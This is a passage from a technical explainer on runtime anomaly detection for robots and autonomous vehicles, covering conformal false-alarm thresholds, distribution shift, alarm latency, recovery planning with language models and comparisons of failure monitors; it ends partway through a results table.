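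Suppose a new nominal observation arrives. The bound requires the n calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1 (the highest). If the threshold is the calibration score with rank k, the new observation causes a false alarm only if its own rank is above k. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is

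(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k / (n + 1)

To keep this at or below a chosen rate α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Since k is a whole number, the rule is to use the calibration score ranked

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration scores and α = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The threshold is the 190th score, and the probability of a false alarm is 10/200, or exactly 5%. Ties between scores can only lower it.

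In this example the ordinary 95th percentile is also the 190th score, so the correction changes nothing, but it matters for small calibration sets. With 20 scores, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rule uses the 20th score instead, which lowers the rate to 4.8%. With fewer than 19 scores, the required rank is higher than n, so no calibration score is high enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A 1% bound needs at least 99 scores, and a 0.1% bound needs at least 999.

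The bound holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they have only one. With 19 scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the highest of the 19. There is a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance that all 19 fall in the lowest 90% of nominal scores, which would put the true false-alarm rate above 10%. A larger set makes this less likely. With 199 scores, the true rate still averages 5%, but its standard deviation from one calibration set to another is only about 1.5 percentage points.

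The share of frames flagged is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of a car's driving is at night, the detector could flag 40% of night-time frames and about 1% of daytime ones, and the overall rate would still be about 5%. Someone who drives mostly at night would find the detector useless. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but they then need enough scores from each.

Engineers can easily violate exchangeability without noticing. The 199 scores from consecutive frames of one 20-second clip provide little more information than the score of a single frame. Leave-one-out scores do not fit the argument exactly, because each stored embedding helps to determine the scores of the others. If engineers use the calibration set to choose the encoder or the number of neighbours, its scores will probably be lower than those of new data, so they need separate data for those choices.

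Conformal prediction controls the false alarm rate for any score, but the detection rate depends on how well that score separates anomalies from nominal data. The derivation does not involve anomalies, so a detector that output random numbers regardless of the camera input would still satisfy the 5% bound, but it would catch only 5% of anomalies.

### What 5% means on a moving robot

At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame produces 1,800 false alarms an hour, or an average of one every two seconds. Consecutive frames look alike, so the alarms will come in bursts and cause fewer separate interruptions, but still far too many for a robot that stops at each one. To average one false alarm an hour, the per-frame rate α must be 1/36,000, and a conformal threshold at that level needs at least 35,999 exchangeable scores. An hour of video has that many frames, but they are far from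 exchangeable with frames from another day.

The rarity of anomalies makes matters worse, as in the earlier drive where only about one alarm in seventy was real. If a share p of frames is anomalous, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 1 frame in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 1.9% of alarms are real. Catching every anomaly would raise that share only to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, but it would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

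The numbers are easier to work with when counted by episode instead of by frame. If something goes wrong in 1 episode in 20, and the detector flags 95% of those episodes and 5% of the others, half of its alarms are real. But a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per frame has a much higher false-alarm rate per episode. Even if a 30-second episode contained only 20 independent moments, 64% of normal episodes would include at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

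### Smoothing and episode maximums

A robot can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row, for example three, before it reacts. This removes momentary glitches, such as a flash of glare, but has little effect on a harmless object that stays in view. If false alarms in different frames were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the 5% rate to 0.05³, or about 4.5 false alarms an hour. The actual rate would be higher, because whatever makes one frame look odd is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

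Averaging the score over recent frames has a similar effect and causes a delay. If nominal scores are around 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and an obstacle raises the score to 0.5, a ten-frame average passes the threshold only at the sixth frame that shows the obstacle. At ten frames per second, that is half a second after the first, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time. An obstacle visible for five frames or fewer would never trigger an alarm. Park and colleagues average at an earlier stage, combining the embeddings within each short window before scoring them. In either case, engineers have to calibrate on the smoothed scores, because a threshold for single frames would be too high for averages.

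To bound the false-alarm rate for whole episodes, engineers can run the robot through n successful episodes, record the highest score from each, and apply the conformal rule to those n scores. This works because an episode contains an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, so it doesn't matter how similar the frames within an episode are. However, each episode may take minutes to record and yields only one calibration score. A 5% bound needs at least 19 successful episodes, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score from any of them.

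A constant threshold of this kind also has to be high enough for the most variable part of the task. A robot arm's scores may be low and steady while it reaches for a cup, then fluctuate when its fingers close and hide the cup from the camera. A threshold high enough for the grasp will miss a moderate anomaly during the reach. Park and colleagues reject a fixed threshold for this reason.

### Thresholds that change over time

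Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary during an episode while keeping one bound for the whole of it. They use functional conformal prediction, which treats each episode's scores as a curve and draws a band that most successful curves stay within:

1. Divide the held-back successful episodes into two groups, A and B.
2. For each time step t, compute the mean score μₜ in group A and a width wₜ, which can be constant or larger where the scores vary more.
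3. For each episode in group B, find how far its score sₜ rises above the mean at its worst moment: D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ.
4. Choose h as a high quantile of the values of D. The conformal rule gives the rank to use.
5. Set the threshold for time step t at μₜ + h·wₜ.

(The paper's printed formula for D subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure unusually low scores.) A new successful episode crosses the band only if its D exceeds h. Each episode's curve therefore reduces to one number, D, and the earlier argument about ranks applies to it.

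Suppose a task has three stages, with mean scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20 and widths of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05. If h is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.175, 0.80 and 0.275. A score of 0.40 triggers an alarm in the third stage but is below the mean in the second. Any constant threshold low enough to catch it in the third stage would also flag the second stage of an average successful run.

Xu and colleagues tried nine scores, most of them learned, on simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the real robot. They also tested the plan-agreement detector from *Unpacking Failure Modes*, which uses a constant threshold. In simulation, it usually raised alarms after a successful episode would have finished. The constant threshold may partly explain this, but the detector also uses a different score, so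 the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a time-varying band.

### Matching the stage of the task

A band indexed by time assumes that every episode runs at the same pace. If a robot pauses for two seconds before grasping a cup, the detector will compare the start of the grasp with the band for the middle of a grasp, and may raise a false alarm.

In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (April 2026), Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret set the threshold by the stage of the task instead of elapsed time. Their system, FIDeL, divides each camera image into patches and embeds them with DINOv2 or an older image network. It stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature, for every patch and time step, across a set of human demonstrations, rather than every embedding. FIDeL compares each new frame with every stored time step by finding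 the matching between new and stored patches that has the smallest total distance, a calculation known as optimal transport. The lowest total across all time steps is the novelty score, and the time step that produced it is FIDeL's estimate of the current stage. If the robot pauses, its frames keep matching the same stage, so the threshold doesn't change.

The thresholds vary by patch as well as by stage. A patch where the robot's hand moves differently in each demonstration gets a high threshold, and a patch of bare table gets a low one. FIDeL flags a frame if more than a user-set percentage of its patches exceed their thresholds. A vision-language model then compares the frame with a matching one from a demonstration and classifies the anomaly as a failure or as something harmless, such as a person walking past in the background.

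The team tested FIDeL on ten household and industrial tasks in a new dataset, BotFails, in which a person steered the robot arm, and on a soldering task that a learned policy carried out. Before any threshold, its scores had an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for the best score from Xu and colleagues. Adding thresholds for each patch helped most in soldering, where anomalies such as a dropped iron occupy a small part of the picture. On BotFails, the patch thresholds raised balanced accuracy slightly, but a measure weighted by the share of normal frames fell by 0.17 percentage points. Thresholds based on the mean and variance of the scores sometimes matched or beat the time-only conformal ones but did worse overall, because the scores often did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

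When the team counted harmless anomalies as frames that should pass, the share of acceptable soldering frames that passed fell by 23 percentage points. With the vision-language model, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failure frames and passed 74.8% of the others, so it still raised alarms on about a quarter of acceptable frames. Engineers usually aim for a few per cent. This does not contradict the conformal bound, which covers only data like the calibration set, and that set contained no passers-by. FIDeL also calibrates on human demonstrations, which can cause the false alarms on successful runs described earlier.

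The calibration sets were also small, because FIDeL uses a few dozen demonstrations at most, puts half of them in its memory and splits the rest into groups A and B. With 40 demonstrations, group B would have 10. Even setting the threshold at the largest of their 10 deviations would guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, published in October 2026, the same team (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret) presented a second detector that uses the same kind of band. They describe its false-alarm level as approximate because they use the ordinary quantile without the conformal correction.

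Their second detector tracks object positions instead of comparing patches. On four of the BotFails tasks, after calibration, its decisions had a correlation of 0.68 with the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best of the older methods, which included FIDeL, reached 0.22. On two new tasks, the detector reached 0.64 and the best older method reached 0.33. All the methods used conformal thresholds, so the improvement came from a better anomaly score.

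Matching by stage can miss errors in order or timing, because FIDeL accepts a frame if it resembles any stage of the demonstrations, regardless of what came before. The FIDeL paper gives the example of a robot that has to press buttons in a particular order. If it presses them in the wrong order, each frame may still look like part of a correct run. A robot that gets stuck halfway would also keep matching the same stage, whereas a band based on elapsed time might eventually flag it. Engineers could combine the two approaches by adding a time limit for each stage.

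### When conditions change after calibration

A conformal bound holds only while new nominal data remain exchangeable with the calibration data. When they don't, the bound can fail badly, as it did on the unfamiliar routes described earlier, where CLIP's false-alarm rate was 57%.

Even a modest shift in scores can greatly change the false alarm rate. If nominal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold at their 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If new lighting raises every score by one standard deviation, 26% of nominal frames will exceed the threshold. If it raises them by two, 64% will. A change that lowers the scores is harder to notice because false alarms become rarer while the detector misses more anomalies.

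Xu and colleagues saw both mild and severe effects from changed conditions. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through an episode, and bands from normal runs still worked well. On the real robot, they started one task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, and another with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Most methods using bands from normal runs then flagged most episodes, including successful ones. New bands from successful runs under the changed conditions helped, but collecting those runs means operating the robot in the new conditions before its monitor is reliable there. The researchers also noted that the successful runs were often slow or jerky and perhaps warranted an alarm.

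New tasks are another kind of shift. When Park and colleagues tested kNN with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.758 on seen tasks to 0.639 on unseen ones.

If engineers can predict what will change, they can include it in the calibration set. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (August 2026) tested this idea in *SAFECAST*. They started with SAFE, which trains a small network on a VLA's internal features to predict failure and then sets a time-varying conformal threshold. SAFE learns from failures as well as successes, so it is not a pure novelty detector, but its threshold depends on calibration data in the same way. The team ran the robot again with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, and added these runs to the network's training data, the calibration data, or both. They then tested the resulting detectors under different and often stronger changes, in simulation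 and on a real robot arm.

Averaged over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, every version had a higher F1 score than the original in all four settings. With both additions, for example, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for the VLA π0 in simulation and from 0.41 to 0.54 on the real arm. But this average includes thresholds that would allow false alarms in up to 90% of successful episodes, a rate too high to be practical, so the results at α = 0.05 are more relevant. The last column shows the F1 score of a detector that raises an alarm in every episode.

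| Setting | Original | Added to calibration | Added to training | Added to both | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

At this level, changing only the calibration data made the detector slightly worse in every setting, probably because successful runs under altered conditions have higher and more varied scores, which raise the threshold so that more failures fall below it. Adding these runs to the training data worked better because it changed the scores themselves. For a detector that compares embeddings, the nearest equivalent would be to add successful runs from the new conditions to the experience database. This lowers the scores of similar scenes without raising the threshold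 for everything else, but nobody has tested whether it brings the same benefit.

On the real arm, none of the versions beat a detector that always raises an alarm. Such a detector gets a high F1 when most episodes fail, and judging by the scores in the last column, about 60% of the real episodes failed. Even so, an F1 of 0.15 at α = 0.05 means that the original detector missed most failures. The calibration sets were also very small. For π0 on the real arm, the original set had 14 successful runs and the enlarged one had 23. A 5% bound needs at least 19, so the original set was too small even without being divided into two groups.

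The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled every visual and verbal change they had devised, including new lighting and table textures, than when they used only extra objects and rewordings. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability under arbitrary changes and may still fail under changes unlike those they included.

Engineers can check whether a threshold is still valid by counting false alarms. If it was set to flag 5% of successful episodes but flagged 15 of the last 100 successful ones, conditions have probably changed since calibration. Xu and colleagues suggest that a detector could adjust α automatically during operation, which could bring the false-alarm rate back down. But a rule that raises the threshold whenever alarms become frequent would raise it for a loose camera as well as for harmless new lighting.

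## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it leaves the robot enough time to take a safe action. That time depends on the robot's speed, the distance at which the detector can first recognise the anomaly, and the total delay between the camera and the brakes.

### The time budget

A robot that brakes after an alarm needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the total delay before it starts to brake, and a is its deceleration. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its camera records 10 frames a second. The delays might be:

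- up to 0.1 seconds until the camera takes its next frame
- 0.05 seconds to detect the objects and embed their description
- almost nothing for the search, if the database holds one vector per image
- 0.2 seconds for two more frames, if the software waits for three flagged frames in a row
- 0.15 seconds for the brakes to engage

These add up to 0.5 seconds, in which the car travels 10 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres, so the detector has to flag the anomaly at least 43 metres away. At half the speed, the car needs only about 13 metres in total, so slowing down is a good first response to an uncertain alarm. If the car kept its speed while a language model ran for 18.9 seconds, it would travel 378 metres before it began to brake.

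Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, showed that a detector can raise the alarm too late to prevent a collision. They used a Duckiebot, a small educational robot car controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. Its novelty score came from a variational autoencoder instead of stored embeddings, but similar delays would affect any detector. The car drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres ahead, and the software cut the motors if the score exceeded the 80th percentile of scores on ordinary images. The car stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs. In the other five, the camera had captured an image that scored above the threshold, but the detector finished processing it only after the car had hit the obstacle.

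The detector took a median of 0.54 seconds per image and sometimes much longer. In the collisions, its last two calculations took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds each. The team blamed an operating system that does not guarantee when a task will finish. Engineers therefore need to plan for the slowest calculation they expect, not the typical one. A lower threshold would have stopped the car sooner, but it would also have stopped the car for obstacles still too far away to matter. The threshold at the 80th percentile already flags about one ordinary image in five.

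A more accurate detector can also use up computing time that other software needs. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied a detector that shared a computer with the network that decided when to brake. By tuning the two together, they reduced the estimated risk by 42.3% without using more computing resources.

### Keeping recovery paths open

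Braking at every alarm is crude, since many anomalies are harmless and a drone may have nowhere to land. A large language model can judge what an anomaly means, but it takes seconds to answer. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that researchers rarely specify what a robot does while it waits. An exception is a 2024 controller by Sinha and colleagues, which keeps several escape routes available until the answer arrives.

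Their scheme relies on recovery regions, which are states where the robot can remain safely for as long as necessary, such as on the ground in an open field. The controller uses model predictive control, meaning that it plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Let T be the length of a plan and K the longest time the language model may take, with K shorter than T. The scheme works as follows:

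1. At each time step, the controller computes one plan to the robot's goal and one to each of several recovery regions. All the plans must begin with the same action, so that a step towards the goal never makes the recovery plans impossible.
2. The recovery plans must also be identical for the whole of the time K. They branch only after that, so the robot can start to follow them before anyone has chosen a region.
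3. If the fast detector raises an alarm, the software sends the language model a description of the scene and a list of the available recovery regions.
4. While the model works, the robot follows the shared part of the recovery plans. This usually slows it down, because flying on at full speed would put some of the regions out of reach.
5. If the model judges the anomaly harmless, the robot resumes its task. Otherwise it follows the branch to the region that the model chose.

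Sinha and colleagues proved that if the controller can find such a set of plans at the start, the robot always stays within the limits on its position, speed and controls, and always has at least one recovery region within reach. If the language model chooses a region, the robot arrives there within T + 1 time steps of the alarm and stays. The proof works because a valid plan is still valid one step later. After the robot carries out the first action, the remaining actions still lead to the recovery region, and the robot can fill the extra step at the end by staying there.

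The theorem assumes that the controller has an exact model of how the robot moves, that the recovery regions are safe, and that the language model answers within K. It does not cover anomalies that the detector misses or bad choices by the language model. An exact model of movement is hard to get in practice. When the team's real drone landed on a box, air pushed back from the surface forced it upwards, and their model did not include this effect.

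The team simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, with K set to 1.5 seconds and T to 4 seconds. In 100% of flights, the drone reached the region that the language model chose. The success rate was 23% for a controller that also maintained recovery plans but flew on normally until the model's answer arrived, and 15% for one that started planning a recovery only then. In one example, the drone had already flown past two grassy fields when the model selected one of them for landing, and it crash-landed elsewhere.

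The theorem predicts 100% when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulation. The two lower figures are more informative because they show how much a 1.5-second delay can lower the success rate. All three figures measure how often the drone reached the chosen region, not whether that region was the right choice.

Measured reasoning delays were longer than the 1.5 seconds used in the simulation, which came from another team's measurements with a conversational prompt. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to reason in writing, and GPT-4 took 18.9. With GPT-4, the controller would have had to plan more than 18.9 seconds ahead and keep the drone close to every recovery region throughout. The other steps were much faster. On the drone's onboard computer, object detection and embedding took 0.053 seconds and planning added 0.023, so together they could run ten times a second.

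The team therefore used GPT-3.5 for the real flights. They timed 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the response times. They planned 10 seconds ahead and kept the drone below 1 metre per second. About one query in twenty would take longer than K and break the theorem's assumption. None did during the flights, and the team left handling late answers to future work. The drone diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding zone when both were occupied. The flights were demonstrations, so they do not provide a success rate.

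GPT-3.5 was quicker than GPT-4 but less reliable. On the written air-taxi scenes, it recognised 82% of dangerous anomalies and called for a recovery on 28% of harmless ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 89% and 10%.

### Faster answers and earlier preparation

Newer models respond faster than GPT-4 did, but still too slowly for a fast vehicle. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports the median time several models took to handle an operator's command to a humanoid robot. The table compares these medians with the averages from Sinha and colleagues. Only large differences are meaningful, because the tasks differ and the 2026 figures for cloud models include every call to the robot's software.

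| Model | Typical wait (seconds) | Distance covered at 20 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written reasoning (2024 test) | 18.9 | 378 |
| GPT-3.5, written reasoning (2024 test) | 3.1 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 88 |
| Qwen3 8B, on a local graphics card | 1.26 | 25 |

The cloud models in the 2026 test are small and built for quick answers, and stronger models have since appeared. The slowest answers matter more than the medians, because K has to cover them. The 95th percentile was 13.0 seconds for GPT-4o-mini, about three times its median, and 1.66 seconds for the local Qwen model. A local model also keeps working when the network fails.

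Cutting the reasoning short saves time but leads to worse decisions. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a simulated robot had to interpret signs and make deliveries in a building with pedestrians. When it answered immediately, it made the wrong decision 25% of the time on signs and 37% on deliveries. With full reasoning, these rates fell to 1% and 2%.

Another solution is to do the slow reasoning during normal operation. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system in which a vision-language model picks out possible landing places and a reasoning model lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature". On a drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an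 alarm, the drone needed 0.011 seconds to check a place for these dangers and 1.28 seconds to plan a route.

The safety check compares embeddings with those of listed dangers as well as with past experience. It rejects a place if the description of what is there lies closer to one of the dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions do. For example, it can accept a ladder but reject a person on a ladder. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best text encoder reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best reasoning model asked on the spot. Two other encoders reached 0.73 and 0.66, so the result depends heavily on the encoder. Preparing in advance can also fail because the reasoning model may not think of the danger that arises, or because a landing place that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it.

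If a robot still uses a slow model after an alarm, engineers can keep the emergency response separate from it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that took a median of 0.59 seconds to choose an action, or 0.165 seconds with help from a nearby computer. The connection timed out on 0.4% of decisions. The check that prevents unsafe actions took 0.014 seconds and always ran on the robot, so a lost connection could delay a good action without disabling the check.

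### Reusing behaviour from similar situations

A robot arm that meets an unfamiliar object often needs neither a landing place nor an emergency stop. If it has never seen a pencil but can pick up a pen, the same movement will probably work. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, used an embedding alarm to trigger this kind of reuse:

1. The detector compares the current embedding with those of the training observations by cosine similarity, and raises an alarm if the scene is unfamiliar.
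2. A human expert describes what corresponds to what, for example "match pencils with pens".
3. From each stored demonstration, the software takes the moment when the arm's position was closest to its current one. It ranks these moments by how well the matched objects overlap in the two images.
4. If the best matches lead to conflicting movements, the robot asks the expert for more detail.
5. The software averages the embeddings of the best matches and gives the result to the control policy in place of the current embedding. The policy then acts as if the pencil were a pen.

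The team tested two tasks: sweeping rubbish towards the correct side for its type, and putting an object into a cup. They tried three unfamiliar objects per task, ten times each. With these objects, the method raised the success rate by 76 percentage points on both tasks compared with the unaided policy.

The team also tried retrieval without the expert, using the stored scenes with the most similar embeddings. On the sweeping task, this succeeded in 37% of attempts with DINOv2 embeddings and 33% with the policy's own. On the cup task, both had a 0% success rate. DINOv2 matched a napkin with crumpled paper, which it resembles, but failed on tortilla chips and drawing pins, because an object's appearance does not show which kind of rubbish it is. An embedding that can detect an unfamiliar scene may therefore still fail to find the past situation that would help.

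The method needs an available expert, and it works only if some learned behaviour suits the new object. The robot also asked for help in familiar scenes. On the sweeping task, it made an average of 5.2 requests per attempt with tortilla chips and 3.8 with crumpled paper, which was in its training data.

### Stopping to ask and learning from the answer

On 23 November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person to help. The researchers then retrain the robot on the situations that caused trouble, which reduces the training needed by up to 20%, according to *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a release on the German science news service idw. They store each new skill in a separate add-on to the network, called an adapter, so that new training does not overwrite old skills.

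The method for measuring uncertainty appears in a paper from June 2026 by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. It does not use embedding distance or an experience database. Instead, the team fine-tunes two copies of the same VLA on the same data in a different random order and measures how much they disagree. At each step in refining random noise into a movement, each copy outputs a vector v that indicates how to change the draft. The score is the average over all steps of

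s / (1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where s rises from 0 towards 1 as the movement takes shape, so disagreement in the later steps counts for more. The two copies should agree in situations that their training covered well and diverge elsewhere.

In tests that included unfamiliar objects and other changes, this score predicted failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, which was 8 percentage points above the best alternative. That alternative is closely related to the detectors described here because it estimates how common an observation's embedding is in the policy's training data. The main difference was in false alarms. The disagreement score raised no alarm in 81% of successful episodes, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. The robot would still have stopped in about one in five of the episodes it was going to complete. In the real-robot tests, running the second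 copy added 0.089 seconds each time the robot planned a movement.

Römer and colleagues tested the retraining separately from the alarms. They scored images of possible starting scenes before the robot moved, then asked for demonstrations of the tasks and scenes with the most disagreement. After 150 demonstrations on three real tasks, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to catch up, if they did at all. This roughly matches the announced saving of 20%.

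One of those alternatives used greedy selection, like PatchCore's, to request demonstrations of the most visually varied scenes. With one simulated policy, it ended at a success rate of 63.9%, no better than random selection at 64.8%, while selecting by the disagreement score reached 74.8%. With another policy, selecting for visual variety did better than random selection (49.0% compared with 45.1%) but worse than disagreement (52.9%). A robot therefore doesn't always learn the most from scenes that look new.

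A robot that stops at its first alarm may not lose much useful training data. *RECALL* (2026), which uses a different measure of uncertainty, found that demonstrations from the first uncertain moment in an episode improved a VLA as much as demonstrations from every uncertain moment.

### The cost of needless stops

A robot that stops and waits in a laboratory may delay a researcher by a few minutes, but on a public road it can hold up everyone behind it. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.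 Axios warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that hundreds of cars could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

These requests may not have come from a novelty detector, but such a detector could cause the same problem, because an event unfamiliar to one car is usually unfamiliar to the whole fleet. Suppose 100 robots each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. One person can barely handle the resulting 50 minutes of work an hour. If a snowfall raises the rate to ten requests an hour per robot, the fleet needs at least nine people at once.

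Stopping isn't always safe either. In the simulated building from *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, the robot never hit a pedestrian while moving. But the pedestrians never gave way, and in 23% of missions one walked into the robot after it had stopped. Real people would usually step around it, but a car that stops on a motorway could be hit from behind.

Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore real ones. In the earlier example where one alarm in seventy was real, an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 69 times out of 70, so little in their daily experience would discourage the habit. If a detector catches 95% of anomalies but its operator acts on only 60% of real alarms, the system responds to 57% of anomalies.

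A second check can reduce the number of alarms that operators have to handle. If GPT-4 did this check and performed as it did on the air-taxi scenes, it would dismiss 90% of the false alarms in that example and 11% of the real ones. About one in nine of the remaining alarms would be real. Engineers can also match the response to the score, so that the robot only slows down for a slightly unusual scene but stops and calls a person for a very unusual one. Engineers can check whether operators still pay attention by occasionally staging an anomaly and counting how many operators act on it.

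## Comparison with other runtime monitors

Engineers whose embedding detector raises too many false alarms, or warns too late, can switch to another kind of monitor or add one. Most direct comparisons between monitors use robot arms, because a laboratory can repeat a task hundreds of times and record which attempts fail. They measure how well each monitor predicts failure, which a novelty detector measures only indirectly. The results also depend on whether a monitor learned from failures or only from successes.

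### How the alternatives work

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the experience database with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. Engineers train the predictor network to reproduce the target's outputs on nominal observations, and the novelty score is the distance between the two outputs:

s(e) = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖

Here f is the predictor and g is the target. The predictor has learned the right outputs for familiar embeddings but has not been trained on unfamiliar ones. For example, suppose the target computes x² and the predictor is a straight line trained on values near 1. The best line is roughly 2x − 1. At x = 1.1 the outputs are 1.21 and 1.20, so the score is 0.01. At x = 3 they are 9 and 5, so the score is 4.

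Learned density scores estimate how common an observation is among nominal data. Xu and colleagues introduced one such score, logpZO, in their FAIL-Detect system. They train a network to turn nominal embeddings into Gaussian noise through a series of small steps. The network maps a familiar embedding to a typical noise vector z and tends to map an unfamiliar one further from the origin, so the score is ‖z‖². Calculating the density of the embedding itself would also require estimating how much the steps stretch or compress the space, which is hard in high dimensions.

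Other monitors examine the robot's planned actions instead of its surroundings. Many control policies start from random noise, so they can produce different plans from the same image. Wide disagreement among these plans suggests that the policy has no clear solution. STAC, the plan-agreement detector from *Unpacking Failure Modes*, samples up to 256 plans at each step and compares them with the overlapping parts of the previous plans.

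But plans can also differ because a task has several good solutions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) therefore measures entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups. Suppose a robot can reach for a cup at position 1 or 8. If half its plans go to each, their variance is 12.25 and their entropy is 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over all eight positions, the variance is only 5.25 but the entropy is 3 bits. The paper's system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the entropy is high and RND marks the observation as unfamiliar.

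Unlike these methods, classifiers need examples of failure. SAFE, the small network that predicts failure from a VLA's internal features, learns from labels for whole episodes, so the uneventful start of a failed episode also counts as failure during training. Park and colleagues' classifier, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from whole-episode labels, but its training pushes the highest score in each failed episode above the highest score in successful ones. It also finds the moment when a failed episode's score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that moment above the average before it. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead had people mark when the failure began in a small share of the episodes.

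A progress monitor estimates how much of the task remains. *Progress Probes P²* labels each frame of a successful demonstration with the share of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fits a linear formula that predicts this share from a VLA's features. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, the score at time t is

s = p − (1 − t/μ)

where p is the predicted share. Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of it should remain. If the formula predicts that 60% remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, which means the robot has fallen behind.

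Engineers can also show camera images to a vision-language model and ask whether the task is going well, much as GPT-4o judged the driving scenes. This needs no training on the robot's own data, but each answer takes far longer than comparing embeddings. Robometer is a specialised model of this kind, with 4 billion parameters, trained on robot videos to estimate progress.

### Comparisons without failure data

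In March 2025, Xu and colleagues compared nine scores without giving any of them examples of failure. They used 2,000 episodes for four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and 50 for two real tasks. Only the cluster-centre method described earlier, which replaced the whole database with 64 centres, relied on stored embeddings.

Each combination of task, conditions and accuracy measure counts here as one comparison. In simulation, the cluster-centre score was among the best three in 3 of 16 comparisons and never came first. logpZO was among the best three in 11, RND in 10 and STAC in 9. The gap was smaller on the real robot, where the cluster-centre score was among the best three in 7 of 12 comparisons, logpZO in 9 and RND in 8. The real-robot tests left out STAC because it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with at most 0.04 for logpZO. The cluster-centre score was among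 the three fastest to raise an alarm in half of the real-robot settings.

In October 2025, Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with the same cluster-centre score on three simulated and two real tasks. Every monitor that needed training used the same successful episodes, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table shows averages over the five tasks. Warning time is when a monitor flagged a failing episode, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the time limit.

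| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres | 0.61 | 0.09 |
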